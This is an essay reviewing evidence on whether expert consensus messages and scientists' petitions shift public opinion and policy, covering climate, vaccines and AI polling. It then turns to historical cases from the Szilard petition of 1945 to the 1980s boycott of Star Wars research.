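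Asking people questions before showing them a consensus message can also change how they react to it, as *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* found in an experiment on medicinal cannabis. Many participants in that experiment moved away from the experts' view.

Another worry is that people who have just read "97 per cent" repeat the number from memory or to please the researchers. Nearly a third of those who saw the message in 2015 gave exactly that answer. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* addresses this with data from two much larger experiments. Even if every answer at or near 97 per cent came from memory or a wish to please, the message would still have corrected some people's estimates. Those who answered 97 per cent also changed their own beliefs slightly more than the others did, which is the opposite of what memory alone would produce.

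### From perceived agreement to policy

Van der Linden and colleagues call their explanation the gateway belief model. A person learns that scientists agree more than they had thought, and this changes what the person believes about the climate and how much they worry. The new beliefs and worry then increase support for public action, even though the message doesn't mention any policy.

In the 2015 results, the message's effect shrank at each step from perceived agreement to support for action. On average, the message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points. Each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 points more worry. These beliefs also increased worry a little. Each extra point of worry went with 0.19 points more support for action,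 and each extra point of either belief went with 0.08 points more support.

Multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the results gives the total effects. The 12.8-point increase in perceived agreement raises belief in climate change by about 1.5 points, belief in human causation by about 1.9 points and worry by about 1.3 points. It raises support for action by only about half a point out of 100.

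Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, disputed even this in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017). The original paper had pooled the message groups with the control group when it reported changes in belief, worry and support. Kahan separated them and found that support for action was 2.5 points higher in the message groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the first step in the model was experimental, because the researchers had randomly assigned who saw a message. The later steps, such as the one from worry to support, were correlations.

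van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, replied that the message had directly influenced key beliefs, and that it affected support indirectly. Kahan was right that the 2015 data did not demonstrate an effect on support. But they couldn't rule one out either. The control group had only about 100 people, and the difference of 2.5 points had a standard error of about 2.3. An effect of half a point would have been invisible.

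The team therefore repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, in *The gateway belief model*. This time the message increased support for action, but only slightly. Researchers usually express such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual answers). *The Gateway Belief Model (GBM)* (van der Linden, 2021) gives a *d* of 0.88 for perceived agreement and 0.09 for support. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the message would estimate more scientific agreement than a random person who didn't about 73 per cent of the time. For support, the figure is between 52 and 53 per cent, where 50 would mean no effect.

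Other teams found the same pattern. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination in a meta-analysis, *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, which covers perceived consensus and factual beliefs but not policy. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested the message outside the few rich countries where most earlier experiments took place.

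| Study | Evidence | Perceived agreement | Factual beliefs | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Linden and colleagues' replication | 6,301 people | 0.88 | Increased | 0.09 |
| van Stekelenburg and colleagues | 43 experiments | 0.55 | 0.12 | Not covered |
| Većkalov and colleagues | 10,527 people | 0.47 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.02 |

The figure of 0.02 has a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.08, so it is compatible with no effect. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), which combines nine studies with 12,975 participants, does find an increase in support for action. Van der Linden co-authored both the meta-analysis and the 27-country test, so the differing results don't reflect a dispute between opposing groups of researchers. It remains uncertain whether one message has a very small effect on policy support or none.

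Većkalov and colleagues also tried a stronger message, telling some participants that 88 per cent of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This raised people's estimates of that agreement, but it produced no more worry or support for action than the 97 per cent figure alone. Participants had already guessed the 88 per cent fairly accurately, so there was little to correct. The researchers also suspect that 88 per cent might not be high enough to persuade people.

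This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use consensus messages about AI. No survey has found that 88 per cent of AI researchers support a restriction on development, and anyone describing AI Impacts' 2023 survey honestly would have to say that 35 per cent of respondents preferred slower progress. That message might well reduce support for a slowdown among people who had assumed that most experts wanted one, though van der Linden notes that few researchers have tested messages about low agreement.

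Outside the laboratory, people also hear from those who dispute the consensus. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which the consensus message alone raised perceived agreement by nearly 20 points. Among people who also saw a real petition denying that humans are disrupting the climate, almost all of that gain disappeared. The effect fades even without opposition. Van der Linden cites one study in which about half of it disappeared within a week, and others in which nothing remained after several months.

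Repeated messages might work better than a single sentence. Van der Linden also argues that small effects can have large consequences, which is true when millions of people receive the message and the vote is close. But most people never read an open letter and at best see a headline about it.

### When the advice is closer to the decision

The gap between a message's effect on belief and its effect on support is smaller in some experiments on vaccines. Learning that a vaccine is safe gives people a direct reason to support it, whereas people who accept that humans are warming the planet still have to decide who should pay to stop it. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, the message had an effect of 0.60 on perceived agreement and 0.44 on support. But the control group had only 43 people, and the true effect on support could plausibly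 be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that messages about vaccines raised perceived agreement by about 10 points, but it does not establish that this increased support.

Better evidence comes from a Czech field study, which *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* cites in support of consensus messages. Bartoš and colleagues (2022) surveyed nearly 10,000 doctors and found that about 90 per cent trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. Most of the public thought that only about half of doctors did. When the researchers told a random group of people the true figure, vaccination in that group rose by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted for months. The doctors' agreement was very high, and the public had badly underestimated it. People could also act on the news by booking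 an appointment, whereas a reader who becomes more worried about superintelligence has nothing as simple to do.

Johnston and Ballard (2016), in *Economists and Public Opinion*, tested how Americans respond to expert agreement about policies themselves. When people were told where economists stood on economic questions, their opinions moved modestly towards the economists' views. They were more willing to follow economists on technical questions than on politically symbolic ones. By analogy, AI researchers might influence public opinion more on how regulators should test a model than on whether the United States should slow down while competing with China.

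Legislators aren't typical survey participants, so experiments on officials are especially relevant. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials. In the first, officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies on early childhood programmes. They changed their expectations after seeing the results, and valued large studies more than small ones. In the second, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Informing a mayor raised the probability that the municipality adopted such letters by 10 percentage points.

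The experiment by Hjort and colleagues is unusually direct evidence that research can change what a government does. The mayors learned about a cheap measure that they could introduce themselves and that raised money. The signatories of the pause letter asked governments to do something harder, which was to impose a moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 if the labs did not quickly pause voluntarily. No trial had shown that this would work. Hjort and colleagues gave the mayors findings rather than a list of researchers who wanted a policy, so their result supports briefings on specific measures more than it supports collecting names.

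There is less evidence on what officials think about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. Neither study showed an expert warning to a randomly chosen group of officials, so neither shows how officials would respond to one.

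### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues found in *Learning from and about scientists* that messages about climate consensus affect how people see climate scientists as well as climate change. Some scientists refuse to campaign because they fear losing the public's trust. Two experiments that tested this fear had very different results.

Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. Depending on the group, the scientist reported a finding, described the dangers of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of policies, called for action in general, or argued for a particular policy. Participants found the scientist about as credible when he demanded limits on emissions from coal power plants as when he only reported a finding. They found him less credible when he called for more nuclear power stations.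 None of the posts measurably reduced trust in climate scientists as a group.

Zhang (2023) tested the effects of the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. In an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, some participants read about the endorsement and others didn't. Reading about it greatly reduced Donald Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*. It also lowered their trust in scientists in general and made them much less likely to request the journal's articles on COVID-19 vaccines when offered them. Biden supporters' trust hardly increased, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's mind about the candidates.

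These results are compatible because the two experiments tested different kinds of advocacy. A scientist who wants limits on coal emissions is recommending a way to deal with the problem they study. *Nature* took a side in an election, which gave half the country reason to see its editors as opponents. Zhang also reported Trump supporters' reactions separately, and an average over all Americans would have hidden part of them. Finally, participants could already feel loyalty or hold a grudge towards a real, familiar journal, but not towards an invented scientist.

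Kotcher and colleagues' result is also less reassuring than it first appears, because only about 200 people saw each of the six versions of the post, too few to reliably detect a small loss of credibility. The nuclear result shows that the choice of policy matters too. People may have been surprised to hear that recommendation from a climate scientist, or they may just have disliked nuclear power.

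A letter asking for safety tests resembles the coal post more than the Biden endorsement. The risk would increase if voters came to associate AI restrictions with one party, or if signatories endorsed candidates who supported them. AI researchers begin with some goodwill. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 69 per cent named sources such as academic and non-profit AI researchers and international bodies among those they would trust most on AI safety. Trust in AI companies and their leaders was much lower. Employees who sign a statement may therefore be less persuasive to the public than academics, even if they know more about unreleased models.

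### Warnings of extinction and present harms

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors rejected the pause letter, arguing that talk of uncontrollable digital minds obscured the harm companies were already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in three experiments during 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain through Prolific, an online service that pays research participants.

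Participants in three groups read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

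The stories about extinction increased belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The adjusted *P* value is the probability of a result at least this large if the stories had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

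| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
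| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The third study, which had more participants, did not reproduce the fall. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

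Ratings are a lenient test, though, because participants can give every problem a ten, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time. The critics worried about what journalists, funders and legislators would neglect, which a survey of individuals can't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, citing an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

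*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms in the wider debate has held steady or grown alongside such talk. This is evidence that extinction has not simply replaced current harms as a topic. But both subjects became more prominent as AI spread, and current harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

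There is also a practical argument for talking about nearer dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages with 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. But greater concern doesn't necessarily lead to support for a particular law. Someone who fears for their job may want retraining or unemployment insurance and have no interest in limits on superintelligence.

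None of these AI experiments isolates the effect of expert signatures. Hoes and Gilardi compared stories with different content, so their results can't show whether a warning is more persuasive when a thousand researchers endorse it. A direct test would give everyone the same statement about AI and show the list of signatories to only some of them, chosen at random. A third group could also see an opposing statement, since people who follow AI news will come across one.

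### Polls after a wave of warnings

In late September 2026, after leaders of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown, AP-NORC polled 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said it was too fast. AP-NORC samples the population at random, and the margin of sampling error was 2.9 points, so the poll is good evidence that most Americans at the time thought AI was developing too quickly.

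In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. A later poll found a lower share, but the two polls can't show whether the warnings changed opinion in either direction, because the pollsters used different panels and questions. A Fox News poll from January, which RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites, put the share at 59 per cent.

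Polls that repeat a question can measure change more reliably. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, then stayed between 50 and 52 per cent through June 2026. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in 2023, but the public had also just discovered ChatGPT, which could explain the rise too. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 attracted far more signatures than either, but had no visible effect on Pew's next result. The question is about daily life, so people could have become more afraid of superintelligence without changing their answer.

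Other worries were also growing before September. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent, according to Quinnipiac (2026). Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise on a similar question, from 73 to 79 per cent. Someone who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast might have been thinking of unemployment. A truck driver interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) mentioned *The Terminator*, but named job losses, including his own, as his main concern.

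YouGov polled Americans on 18–21 September and reported the results in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Fifty-three per cent of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. The timing of the reported rise is consistent with the warnings having had an effect, but data centres had also become an issue in the midterm elections, and the president had publicly opposed slowing down. Millions of people heard about all of this in the same weeks, and no pollster had a control group of people who hadn't, so the polls can't isolate the effect of the warnings.

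These polls are also a limited guide to what the public would accept. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll found that 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development until the technology is proven safe. The institute campaigns for restrictions and gave participants its own short descriptions of the technology. The CBS News poll of September 2026, taken after another year of AI progress, found that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, but preferred slowing development to stopping it. A legislator could cite either poll and respond to public concern without knowing or caring what caused it.

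If a poll is already under way when experts release a warning, the pollster can compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after. The difference would show the warning's immediate effect, provided that the two groups are otherwise alike and no other big AI story breaks that day. The pollster could interview both groups again a month later to find out whether the effect had lasted.

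## Physicists' petitions and polls on nuclear weapons and missile defence

Physicists have petitioned the US government about nuclear weapons since 1945. Many government files from that year are now open, so historians can use process tracing to follow a petition from one official to the next.

### The bomb and Japan, 1945

In the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, physicists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, were rushing to finish the weapon. The project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had already solved its main problems, according to CERN Courier, and scientists there began to discuss what nuclear energy would mean after the war. The Nobel laureate James Franck led these discussions, and the physicist Leo Szilard was especially active in them, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011).

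In June 1945 Franck's committee finished a report asking the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island, in front of observers from many countries, before using it in the war. The committee was concerned mainly with what would happen after the war. It argued that if the United States built the bomb in secret and used it without warning, other countries would hardly trust it when it proposed an international ban.

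Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, forwarded the Franck Report to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, more than a month before the bomb's first test. In a covering letter, he cautioned that a failed demonstration might prolong the war, and that without a "military demonstration" (using the bomb in war) the world might not accept the sacrifices that lasting peace required. The War Department then consulted a panel of four physicists (J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton himself), who replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", as Gest recounts in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*.

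Franck's committee therefore got a hearing but lost to more senior physicists. The panel told the War Department that scientists disagreed. But its conclusion depended on how Japan's leaders would react to a demonstration, and none of its four members, nor anyone on Franck's committee, was a specialist in Japanese politics. The panel may also have been less united than it appeared. Three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the physicist Karl Darrow wrote that Lawrence had told him he favoured a demonstration, though Lawrence partly disowned this account the following week.

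Szilard wanted to reach President Truman directly. In the spring he had taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass it on, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). In July he began collecting signatures for a petition. In his first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), he asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it, and Szilard then softened the request to attract more signatures. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he asked that the bomb not be used unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The number of Chicago signatories rose only to 70.

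The petition's signers included Eugene Wigner, later a Nobel laureate, but also junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. Wigner took a copy to the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Gest, then a young chemist, signed it. Gest later counted 67 Oak Ridge names in the National Archives. Military officers stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it.

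Colleagues also talked Szilard into using official channels. He gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* documents that Groves had been looking for evidence against Szilard since at least 4 July, when he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser about him. The petition arrived at Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still in Europe. Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file, and the president never saw it. The army had issued the order to use the bomb a week earlier, on 25 July, and an American crew dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August.

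The petition clearly didn't influence Truman. Groves's delay may explain this, but it seems more likely that the government had already made up its mind, because similar arguments had reached people near the top by faster routes. Byrnes had heard them from Szilard, Stimson's department had considered the Franck Report, and Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy, had objected to using the bomb without warning. According to Gest, who draws on the historian Alice Kimball Smith, Bard even met with Truman and argued that the naval blockade made an invasion unnecessary. Since Bard couldn't change the president's mind in person, a petition from 70 scientists probably wouldn't have done so even if it had reached him promptly.

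An official could also have argued that the government had met the petition's main condition. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them. The terms did not mention the atomic bomb or say whether the emperor could stay. Szilard would hardly have considered them detailed enough, but he had not specified how detailed they had to be. The changes he made to widen the petition's appeal had also made its condition easier to meet on a technicality.

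Signing was risky, especially for junior staff. Someone in the government later drew up lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important", apparently to retaliate against them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signatories continued in weapons work after the war, some because they couldn't get security clearance and others because they objected to the work. The risk made signing credible evidence of conviction, but mainly to the officers who were trying to contain the petition. Szilard tried to publish it after Hiroshima, but Groves had it reclassified as secret. An officer explained that readers might think dissent had slowed the project. The public could not read the petition until the late 1950s.

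### The Chicago poll

While Szilard was collecting signatures, Compton asked the chemist Farrington Daniels to find out what the Chicago scientists thought. Section chiefs showed the questions to staff in secret, and each voter put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he had set out to poll.

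| Option, in brief | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way most likely to bring a prompt surrender at least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Demonstrate it in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
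| 4. Demonstrate it publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep it as secret as possible and refrain from using it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nobody had defined "military demonstration", so a voter might have imagined an explosion over an empty part of Japan, or the destruction of a naval base or a city. If the phrase meant an attack, 61 per cent of voters (options 1 and 2 combined) favoured military use. If it meant a harmless display, 85 per cent opposed full use without some prior demonstration or opposed military use entirely. The bookseller and science blogger Ptak treats the 69 ambiguous votes as votes for a demonstration.

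Compton read them the other way. When he sent the result to Washington on 24 July, he told Nichols that the leading option matched his own preference. Compton had already used the words "military demonstration" for an attack when he forwarded the Franck Report, and he had joined the panel in recommending direct military use. Nichols was therefore sending Groves a poll that seemed to endorse the government's plan at about the same time as a petition against it. There is no record of how each voter understood option 2, so nobody can say which reading is right.

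Even so, the poll weakens the idea that Szilard spoke for an overwhelming majority. Only 13 per cent of voters chose either option that ruled out military use, roughly what he had asked for in his first petition. The poll also weakens the idea that the scientists wanted the bombing of Hiroshima. Under option 2, Japan would have had another chance to surrender before full use, but the United States bombed Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima. Many people who voted for a military demonstration could reasonably have felt that the government had ignored them.

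### Civilian control, 1945–1946

The scientists had much more success a few months later. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a War Department bill to create a powerful atomic energy commission. The bill would have allowed serving officers to sit on the commission and scientists to be imprisoned for long terms for breaking its secrecy rules. May's committee initially held only one day of hearings, and the bill looked likely to pass quickly.

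Many Manhattan Project scientists wanted civilians in charge of atomic energy and more freedom to publish research. Staff at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had formed associations, which joined that autumn in what became the Federation of American Scientists. But Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence at first endorsed the May–Johnson bill. As in the summer, the younger scientists opposed the government's most eminent advisers.

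This time the scientists could argue in public. Besides issuing statements, they sent people to Washington, rented an office there, taught legislators some nuclear physics and spoke to churches, unions and women's groups. Their protests helped force another hearing and slow the bill. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, took testimony from Szilard and others, and in December he introduced a rival bill for a civilian commission. When Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed giving a military board a broad right to review the commission's work, the scientists and their allies organised a large letter-writing campaign, and he narrowed the proposal. Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946, exactly a year after the petition reached Stimson's office.

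The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the scientists the civilian control of atomic energy they wanted, but not the openness. Congress kept a military liaison committee and imposed strict secrecy on nuclear research, partly because news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken in February. The Act also did nothing to establish international control, which many of the scientists considered more important.

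The scientists also had help from officials with different motives. White House staff disliked the May–Johnson bill because it gave the president too little power over the commission, and Truman withdrew his support for it. He might have insisted on changes without any campaign, but the scientists probably contributed in two ways. They helped to delay a bill that its sponsors were trying to rush through, which gave opponents in the White House and Senate time to organise. Later, Vandenberg narrowed an amendment soon after the public had protested against it. The campaign is a plausible cause of both changes because it came at the right time and targeted the decisions that legislators revised.

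### The test ban, 1955–1963

By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs. That July the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto signed by himself, nine others and Albert Einstein, who had died in April, a few days after signing. The signatories asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. No government could have adopted this as a law, but the signatories also called on scientists to meet and assess the danger.

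Joseph Rotblat signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and helped organise the meetings that followed from it. Few wartime bomb scientists questioned whether to keep working when Germany's defeat seemed certain, but Rotblat, whom CERN Courier describes as a notable exception, left. The first meeting took place in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, with 22 participants, including scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Many Pugwash participants could speak privately to officials at home, so their ideas could reach governments without a mass campaign.

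Historians can trace at least one idea from scientists to government negotiations. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests and reduce the need for foreign inspectors. In December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept such stations. The scientists had influenced the negotiations, but the two governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed the next year did not include the stations.

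In May 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started a petition asking American scientists to support an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. He argued that radioactive fallout harmed people's health and that a ban would be a first step towards disarmament. About 2,000 scientists signed within weeks. Pauling then collected signatures abroad, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a list of more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries who had signed.

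The petition attracted official attention. President Eisenhower suggested in June 1957 that scientists were speaking outside their own fields and that the campaign looked organised. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security summoned Pauling and asked who had helped him gather the names. He admitted to organising the petition but refused to name the volunteers who had helped, because he feared they would suffer for it. He risked a charge of contempt of Congress, but the subcommittee didn't pursue one. Thomas Dodd, the senator who led the questioning, co-sponsored a resolution in May 1963 calling for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and underwater.

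In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The timing makes it hard to credit Pauling's petition, although the Nobel committee announced his Peace Prize on the day the treaty took effect. The petition was more than five years old by then, and India's prime minister had called for a halt to testing even earlier, in 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. The nuclear powers suspended testing in late 1958, a few months after Pauling delivered his list, but the Soviet Union had already announced its own halt that March. It resumed testing in 1961, and the United States soon followed.

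Fallout data and public protest probably had a larger effect. Researchers in St Louis measured radioactive strontium in children's baby teeth, which gave parents a more immediate reason to worry than a list of scientists did. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women demonstrated against nuclear weapons. When Kennedy defended the treaty on television in July 1963, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones and leukaemia in their blood. Pauling had helped make fallout a public issue, so the explanations partly overlap. But no known document shows that Kennedy decided to seek a treaty because of the signatures.

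The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 explains the treaty's timing better than its contents. Britain and the United States had proposed a ban on the same three kinds of test that August, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. Khrushchev accepted such a ban in 1963, after the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war and while his relations with China were deteriorating. The three governments left out underground tests because of difficulties with inspection. The treaty reduced fallout, but tests continued underground and it did not lead to the disarmament that Pauling wanted.

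### Refusing money for Star Wars, 1985–1986

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was known to many people as Star Wars. In the spring of 1985 its research office invited academics to apply for funding and received about 3,000 inquiries. Officials described the universities' response as "immediate and overwhelming", which angered scientists who thought grant applications were being presented to Congress as support for the programme.

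The postdoctoral researcher David Wright and the graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating a pledge at Cornell University in June, according to Physics Today. Their campaign merged with a similar one by physicists at the University of Illinois. In the text that the American Physical Society reproduces, signatories promised not to seek or accept SDI money, called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and said they hoped to persuade Congress not to support it. They could have refused the money privately, but a key reason for signing was to tell Congress and the public where they stood, according to *Interface with the Public*, the society's teaching material on research ethics.

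By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986 the organisers counted 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students as signatories, with majorities in 59 physics departments, as Physics Today reported in *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. British scientists circulated a similar pledge, and 545 of the 1,051 in the departments it reached signed it, according to *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

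Because departments have staff lists, it is possible to calculate what share of their physicists signed. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physicists at Illinois, or 73 per cent, had signed by the end of September 1985. But the organisers were keen to publicise their majorities, and colleagues may have pressed one another to sign. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina urged extreme caution about such pressure, though he was himself deeply concerned about SDI's goals. Pressure came from the other side too. William Sweet reported that a senior Pentagon official had told senators he didn't want to fund outspoken opponents of the Defense Department's aims, even for basic research.

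Some scientists also gave up much more than others by signing the pledge. A theoretical particle physicist might never have applied for SDI money, whereas an engineer working on microwaves or particle beams could lose a large grant. At Illinois, the organisers made less progress among engineers than among physicists. Staff at industrial and government laboratories had little control over their funding, so a similar promise could have meant resigning. A dozen scientists therefore wrote a different letter for them to sign, which only asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. The pledge was most popular in physics departments, but that doesn't mean the signatories were insincere.

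Private polls provide a check on the public signatures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against SDI, commissioned a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Fifty-four per cent considered SDI a step in the wrong direction, and 29 per cent disagreed. Respondents opposed deploying it by 62 to 23 per cent, but supported basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 per cent. So most physicists shared the pledge's opposition to a missile shield, but not necessarily its objection to research.

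Two polls of the National Academy of Sciences show how much survey methods matter. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members living in the United States. His letter (Shurcliff, 1986) opened by calling the Strategic Defense Initiative "doomed to failure", and he added his own arguments beneath some of the questions. Just over a third of the members replied, with 461 against the programme and 20 for it. Opponents far outnumbered supporters, but they made up only 31 per cent of the members he had contacted.

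Three Cornell scientists then raised $8,000 for a more careful poll of Academy members in the physical sciences, mathematics and engineering. A university survey unit sent neutral letters, reminders and certified mail and got a 62 per cent response rate, which it raised to 74 per cent by telephoning people who hadn't answered. Physics Today reported that 78 per cent of respondents thought the prospects of building an effective, survivable defence within 25 years were poor or extremely poor. Even if every nonrespondent disagreed, that would still be 58 per cent of the people polled, which makes this one of the few expert polls to establish a majority without any assumption about nonrespondents. Without the telephone calls, the same answers would have guaranteed only 48 per cent.

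Supporters of SDI didn't accept that the majority mattered. The physicist Frederick Seitz, who led a pro-SDI group of about 90 scientists, questioned how many of the Academy members had taken part in the research or understood how seriously the Soviet Union took its own research. His objection has some force when applied to members with unrelated expertise, such as some mathematicians. But in the American Physical Society's survey, opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about SDI.

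Congress gave the Strategic Defense Initiative less each year than Reagan requested, as the budget table in the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-08* shows.

| Fiscal year | Request, $ billion | Appropriation, $ billion | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |

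The pledge can't explain the cut for 1985, because Congress made it before Wright and Gronlund began. It can also explain little of the next cut. In early June 1985, when the pledge was just getting started, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee admitted that many senators already distrusted the programme. More than 700 scientists, including 54 Nobel laureates, had issued an appeal just a few days earlier, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985), but the senators' distrust had built up over a longer debate.

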